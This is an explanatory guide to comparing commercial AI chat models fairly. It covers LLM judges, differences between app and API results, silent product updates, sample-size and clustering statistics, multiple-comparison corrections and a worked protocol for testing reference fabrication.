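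Despite these problems, careful human grading can reveal differences that automatic tests miss. The research group Epoch AI grades models by hand on tasks from its own work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the first version of this test, from October 2026, had 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Because benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) hold the models to the standards they expect of human work, as they explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

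In the November results, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Anyone choosing between them by the index alone would have expected them to do equally well. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. This comparison doesn't test LLM judges specifically, because the index combines many kinds of benchmark, and a few tasks from one workplace can't measure the gap precisely.

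### What to check before using a judge

Before relying on a judge's scores, evaluators should compare it with experts on a sample of the texts they want to grade.

1. Use the same kinds of text. If the main test will compare human and AI outlines, the sample needs both.
2. Have several experts grade each text independently, and report how often they agree with each other. If they match only 56% of the time, a judge's score on that criterion will not mean much, however well it matches them.
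3. Report the results for each criterion separately. A judge that does well on coverage may do badly on claim support.
4. Compare the judge's average scores with the experts' for each source, such as human authors and each model family. This reveals a bonus for AI texts, which a correlation can hide.
5. Change the texts in known ways. Swapping the order or adding repetition should not improve an outline's result, while deleting the comparison between rich and poor districts should lower its score.
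6. Use one set of texts to adjust the prompt and another to test the judge. Repeat the test if the judge model or the prompt changes.

The sample also has to be large enough. For pairs of texts that are independent of one another, the margin of error is roughly:

> 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of pairs on which the judge matches an expert, and n is the number of pairs. If the judge matches on 68% of 50 pairs, the margin is 13 points, so its true rate could be anywhere from 55% to 81%. With 400 pairs, the margin is less than 5 points. Having more experts grade the same ten pairs would not narrow the margin in the same way, because the judge might do unusually well or badly on those ten.

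## How can commercial chat models be compared fairly?

A tester who wants to know which product serves a researcher best as sold should use the settings a customer would have. If the question is which model is better under equal conditions, the settings should be as similar as possible. In both cases, the tester should give every product the same briefs and has to record dates and versions, because a name like "ChatGPT" covers several models and they change often.

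### What a product name hides

A paper that says only "we tested ChatGPT in autumn 2026" could mean any of four models. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's Chat tab to GPT-6. Users on Plus and higher plans got GPT-6 Sol, free users were to get GPT-6 Luna, and the Pro reasoning option ran on GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Seven weeks later, OpenAI was rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for the same tab (Levytam, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, 2026).

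| Setting | How it can change a result | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A new version may write and cite differently. | Fix a dated version where the programming interface offers one. In the app, record the name shown. |
| Free or paid plan | Plans come with different models and limits. | Fix and record it. |
| Reasoning effort | More effort usually gives better output but takes longer. | Fix it if there is a menu. Automatic switching may be invisible. |
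| Web search | Models invent far fewer references with search. | Fix it where there is a switch, and record whether the model searched. |
| Hidden instructions | They can limit length or change tone. | Neither, in the app. |
| Memory of earlier chats | One brief can influence the answer to the next. | Turn it off and open a new chat for each brief. |
| App or programming interface | The app adds layers that the tester can't inspect. | Choose one and record it. |

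Some of these settings can change during a test. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes* (2026), ChatGPT switched paying users to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini when they reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI explains on a help page that, with GPT-5.5, ChatGPT could move a request from the fast Instant mode to Thinking without always showing the switch. A tester who runs 60 briefs in one afternoon may therefore test two models under one name.

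### The app and the programming interface

Many tests use an application programming interface (API), which lets a program query the model directly, while most researchers use the app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the app and the API between March and May 2026. They turned off memory, opened a new chat for each question, sent the app and API requests within seconds of each other and ran everything five times. They also turned off web search in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's app had no switch for it, so they told the model not to search.

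Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The seven systems' app and API rankings matched only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.52, partly because many of the scores were close. On a general knowledge test where all seven scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11. On another test, with scores from 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. An API test will probably identify a much better model, but it can't reliably rank similar ones.

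Adjusting the API settings didn't remove the gap between the apps and the API. When Wang and colleagues added approximate copies of the apps' hidden instructions, the average absolute difference went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. They could not confirm that the app and the API ran the same model, so part of the gap may come from a difference between models. The questions also had short answers, so the gap could differ for research proposals.

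For citations, the choice between app and API may matter more. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions on safety and social bias to GPT-5.3 Instant through ChatGPT and the API, three times each. With search on, the two routes shared only 4% of their cited web addresses. Encarnación and colleagues pooled the three runs before comparing the routes, so this figure doesn't separate the effect of the route from ordinary variation between answers. Still, it suggests that researchers can learn little about which references a ChatGPT user will see by auditing references from the API.

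Researchers can't correct for the difference between API and app results by subtracting a fixed amount, because the difference varies by model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast consistently endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim through the API, scoring it 75, but scored it near zero on the web.

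### Silent updates

The best-known study of changes in chat models' behaviour is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

Most of the fall in GPT-4's accuracy seems to come from a change in how it followed the prompt's instruction to think step by step, so it had not necessarily become worse at arithmetic. In March it followed the instruction, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June they averaged 4 characters, and it called nearly every number composite, which was correct for half the numbers in this test. Without the instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. The effect on a user is the same either way, but a different prompt might have restored much of the accuracy.

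Updates can also reverse a finding. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model name twice, two months apart, and the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour flipped. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that OpenAI could switch to a new version under the same name.

A product can even change while its model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding product in March and April 2026:

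- Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium.
- A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
- A new hidden instruction limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop because of it.

Anthropic has since reversed or fixed all three. The API was unaffected, so an API test would have missed the problem. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce it at first. A similar word limit in a chat app would presumably shorten an outline, and a tester could not tell why.

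### Two questions, two sets of settings

| Setting | Which product is best as sold? | Which model is better under equal conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The app | The API |
| Version | Whatever the plan provides that day | A named and dated version |
| Plan | Plans at a similar price | Does not apply |
| Reasoning effort | The default | Similar effort, or several levels for each model |
| Web search | As the product comes | Off for all, or the same documents for all |
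| Hidden instructions | Left alone | None, or the same text for all |
| A missing feature | Counts against the product | Excluded from the task |

Suppose product A searches the web by default, product B doesn't, and A invents fewer references. A researcher choosing a subscription can fairly count this in A's favor, but it doesn't show that A's model is better, because B's might do just as well with search.

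*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* comes close to comparing models under equal conditions. It gives the exact API names of its three models, and it forced each to search the web, used no hidden instructions and sent identical prompts. But each model used its own company's search tool, so the study compares three combinations of model and search engine. Giving every model the same documents would separate the effect of the model from that of the search engine. Reasoning effort is harder to equalise because "high" may not mean the same amount of computation at different companies.

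### Six chat models and one systematic review

*Human researchers are superior to large language models* (Sollini, Pini and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, November 2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Mistral's Le Chat and Grok. Each had to find the studies for a systematic review of a radioactive treatment for prostate cancer, extract data from them and write the paper. The researchers had already published such a review, with 18 studies, and used it as the answer key. They gave every product the 18 articles for the extraction and writing tasks, so a poor search didn't affect the later results.

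The table shows the results from the second round, on 25 April 2025.

| Product | Studies found (of 18) | Correct data entries (of 198) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 180 (90.9%) |
| ChatGPT o4-mini-high | 9 | 99 (50.0%) |
| Grok 3 | 8 | Not assessed |
| Mistral Le Chat | 3 | 157 (79.3%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 185 (93.4%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Could not search | 162 (81.8%) |

Sollini and colleagues paid for ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro and used the free versions of the rest, which they found no more limited than the paid versions for these tasks. They ran Gemini with Deep Research but list no such mode for ChatGPT, so Gemini's lead in the search may be due to Deep Research as much as to the model. Claude failed the first task as a product, but it had no access to the web or PubMed, so we can't judge from this result how well the model would have searched.

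The study was meant to reflect use by researchers with no training in writing prompts, so each task had one plain prompt, followed where necessary by standard requests such as repeating the criteria or correcting invented citations. This avoids favouring one model, but the number of follow-ups varied, which affected the results. In the first round, ChatGPT's early lists were short and contained no invented papers. The researchers kept asking for more, and the final count was 8 correct papers and 10 invented ones.

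The two rounds of testing were two months apart, and several products changed version in between. Claude's version did not change, yet its share of correct entries fell from 92.4% to 81.8%. If each entry were independently right or wrong, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6.5 points, so the drop probably reflects a change in the product or in how the session went (the articles had to be uploaded three or four at a time). Several runs in each round would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The drop is four times DeepSeek's lead over Gemini, so that lead is weak evidence that DeepSeek is better.

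Five of the study's authors graded each section of the drafts by majority vote, mainly on how closely it matched the human researchers' review. Three of the five had not written that review, but the paper doesn't mention hiding which product wrote which draft. A sound section could lose marks for differing from the review, and no draft could outscore the human researchers because their review was the standard.

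The published review that served as the answer key was also online. Grok found it during the second task and copied its table, so the researchers discarded the result. Other products with web search could have found it during the first task, but the paper doesn't report whether any did.

The text and tables are inconsistent in places. For example, five of six products had an appropriate title in the second round according to the text, but two did according to the table. The text also lists Claude's draft at 4,252 words, exactly the length of the human review, but describes all the drafts as much shorter than that review.

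The study supports the modest conclusion that in April 2025, with plain prompts, none of these products found all 18 studies or wrote a draft that the researchers considered adequate. It doesn't support a general ranking, because Gemini did best at searching, DeepSeek at extracting data and Claude at writing, and all of these results come from a single review. Even the gap between 13 and 9 studies is uncertain, since it is 22 percentage points and treating the 18 studies as independent cases gives a margin of error of about 31 points.

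### 200 references are not 200 cases

References from the same answer tend to be similar in accuracy. The model may invent most of them if the topic is obscure, while nearly all may be real if it's popular. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if references from one answer are no more alike than references from different answers, and 1 if each answer's references are either all right or all wrong.

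> effective sample = references ÷ (1 + (references per prompt − 1) × intraclass correlation)

With 20 prompts, 10 references each and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, this gives 200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 71. The 200 references contain about as much information as 71 independent ones. If 20% of them are wrong, the margin of error is:

> 200 independent references: 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200) = 5.5 points
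>
> effective sample of 71: 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 71) = 9.3 points

Collecting more references per prompt helps very little. More prompts help a lot, as the table shows for the same correlation and error rate.

| Prompts × references | Total references | Effective sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 10 | 200 | 71 | 9.3 points |
| 20 × 50 | 1,000 | 93 | 8.1 points |
| 40 × 5 | 200 | 111 | 7.4 points |
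| 100 × 2 | 200 | 167 | 6.1 points |

The 0.2 is an assumption, and the true figure depends on the task. A tester can avoid guessing by resampling whole prompts. A program draws 20 prompts at random from the test's 20, allowing repeats, and calculates the error rate from all their references. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Kaplan resamples whole questions for the same reason, and cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. In the example above, ignoring the resemblance makes the margin 40% too small.

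### The same briefs for every product

Some briefs are harder than others, and this can hide a real difference between products. Giving every product the same briefs and comparing the results brief by brief removes most of the problem. Here are invented error rates for two products:

| | Brief 1 | Brief 2 | Brief 3 | Brief 4 | Brief 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
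| Product B | 20% | 28% | 42% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Difference (points) | 10 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the products had received different briefs and scored these same averages, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 23 points, too wide to show that one product was better. Because the briefs are the same, only the variation in the bottom row matters, and the margin is about 2 points. Real results are messier, but using the same briefs usually narrows the margin.

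### Repeated runs

A chat model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Encarnación and colleagues found that up to 21% of prompts, depending on the condition, produced different answers across three runs. Those prompts were multiple-choice questions, which leave much less room for variation than outlines do.

Repeated runs also let the tester do what Kaplan calls a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If the two sets differ by 6 points, a 5-point difference between two products is not convincing.

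Repeating a prompt adds less information than using a new one. Suppose a tester has 20 prompts with 10 references each and can double the work. If references from repeated answers are as alike as those from a single answer, running every prompt twice lowers the margin of error from 9.3 to 8.6 points, while adding 20 new prompts lowers it to 6.6. It makes sense to put most of the effort into new prompts and repeat only some of them.

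### Many comparisons

Three products form three pairs, so comparing every pair on four criteria takes 12 tests. If the products were equally good and the tests were independent, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each result needs a p-value below 0.0042. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the products were really equal.) This is strict and can miss real differences. Wang and colleagues had 63 comparisons and used the Benjamini–Hochberg method instead. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that satisfies:

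> p-value ≤ (its position in the list ÷ number of tests) × 0.05

That result and all those above it count as differences, so 42 of the 63 passed. On average, at most 5% of the differences found this way should be false. A tester can also choose one main measure in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

### Prompts tuned to one model

If a researcher refines a prompt until Claude's outlines look right, then gives the same prompt to ChatGPT and Gemini, the comparison favours Claude because the prompt was tuned only on its answers. A plain prompt written before anyone sees the answers is fairer. Another option is to tune a prompt for each product, with the same number of attempts, on briefs that aren't part of the test. This measures what a skilled user could get from each product, which can differ from what a beginner gets.

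### Material that the model has seen

A model may do well on a published review because it learned the review in training or, like Grok, found it online. Newer material reduces the first risk, but what counts as new depends on the model. In the BibTeX study, some AI papers from 2025 came out after the knowledge cutoffs of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash but before the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6's most reliable knowledge. These dates come from the companies, and Anthropic also gives a later one, January 2026, for the training data as a whole. Unpublished briefs are the safest choice because they can't be in any model's training data and no search will return an answer.

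### Models withdrawn before publication

Sollini and colleagues ran the first round of their test in February 2025, nine months before their paper came out. Products now disappear faster than that. In May 2026, OpenAI gave 90 days' notice before removing o3 from ChatGPT, and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. The removals did not apply to the API. If a company removes a model from its app but keeps it in the API, others can repeat an API test of that model but not a test of the app. A result for a withdrawn product can still be useful as a point of comparison if the briefs and answers are public and someone can run the same briefs on its successor.

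### Tests by the companies themselves

Companies publish test results when they launch a model, and they choose the tests, the settings and the competitors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the two models as "a new standard for professional work". *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers saw impressive benchmark results but also unproductive loops and confusing responses. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If so, those testers reviewed a version that nobody could buy. The launch results have the same problem, because the version of Sol that reached the Chat tab a week later had been tuned for that tab.

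The results a company reports for its own chat models can be accurate and still be a poor basis for choosing a product. They are more useful if the company publishes its prompts and settings, so that someone with no stake in the outcome can repeat the test.

### A small protocol for three products

Suppose a research group wants to compare three products as they are sold, each on an ordinary paid plan, to find out which invents the fewest references when outlining a paper.

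1. **Write the plan.** The main measure is the share of references that are fabricated, reported with the number of real ones. The plan also covers how to count refusals and failed answers. The group puts a dated copy online before the first run.
2. **Write 35 new briefs.** Researchers from several fields write them in the same form as the street-tree brief and keep them offline. Five are for trying out the prompt and 30 are for the test.
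3. **Settle on one prompt.** For example: "Write an outline of about 600 words for a paper that addresses every aim in this brief. Then list up to ten published works it should cite, with authors, title, year and DOI. List fewer if you are not sure that ten exist." The group tries it on all three products with the five spare briefs and changes it only if the wording is unclear.
4. **Set up the accounts.** Each product gets a new account with memory, personal instructions and training on chats turned off. The model, reasoning effort and web search stay at their defaults. The group takes screenshots of the settings.
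5. **Run the briefs.** Each brief goes to all three products within the same hour, in random order and in a new chat. There are no follow-up questions. If an answer breaks off, the group tries once more and keeps both versions. After each answer, someone notes the model name on screen, whether the product searched and any message about limits. A week later, the group repeats ten of the briefs, which makes 120 answers in all. It may have to copy them by hand, because OpenAI, for one, prohibits automatic extraction of data in its agreement for ChatGPT Enterprise.
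6. **Grade without names.** A colleague replaces the product names with codes and removes distinctive formatting. A program looks up every reference, and a person searches for those it can't find. Two experts grade the 90 outlines from the first run for coherence and faithfulness to the aims.
7. **Analyse by brief.** The group calculates the differences between products for each brief, resamples whole briefs to get the confidence intervals, and corrects for the three comparisons. The repeated briefs serve as a null test.

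With ten references per outline and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the margin around an error rate of 20% would be 7.6 percentage points for each product. That is precise enough to detect a large difference between products but not a small one. Encarnación and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 197 questions to detect a small difference, equivalent to 20% versus 13%.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

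| | Fabricated references | Real references per outline |
|---|---|---|
| Product A | 12% | 5.3 |
| Product B | 21% | 7.9 |
| Product C | 23% | 7.7 |

| Comparison | Difference in fabricated share | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 points | 2 to 16 |
| A and C | 11 points | 3 to 19 |
| B and C | 2 points | −5 to 9 |

The report could then conclude: "In December 2026, on the plans we tested, product A invented a smaller share of its references than B or C but also supplied fewer real ones. We could not tell whether B or C was better." It should not call A the best model, because the products may have differed in search, effort and hidden instructions.

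So that others can repeat the test, the group should publish:

- the plan, with any departures from it;
- the briefs and the exact prompt;
- every answer in full, including failures, with the date, time, country, plan, model name, reasoning effort and use of search;
- the verdict on each reference and each expert's scores;
- the code for the analysis.

A reporting checklist quoted in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) also includes whether the researchers used the API, a web interface or a local copy, and whether each prompt started a new conversation. Published briefs can end up in later models' training data, so the group could hold back ten of the 30 and release them after a second test.
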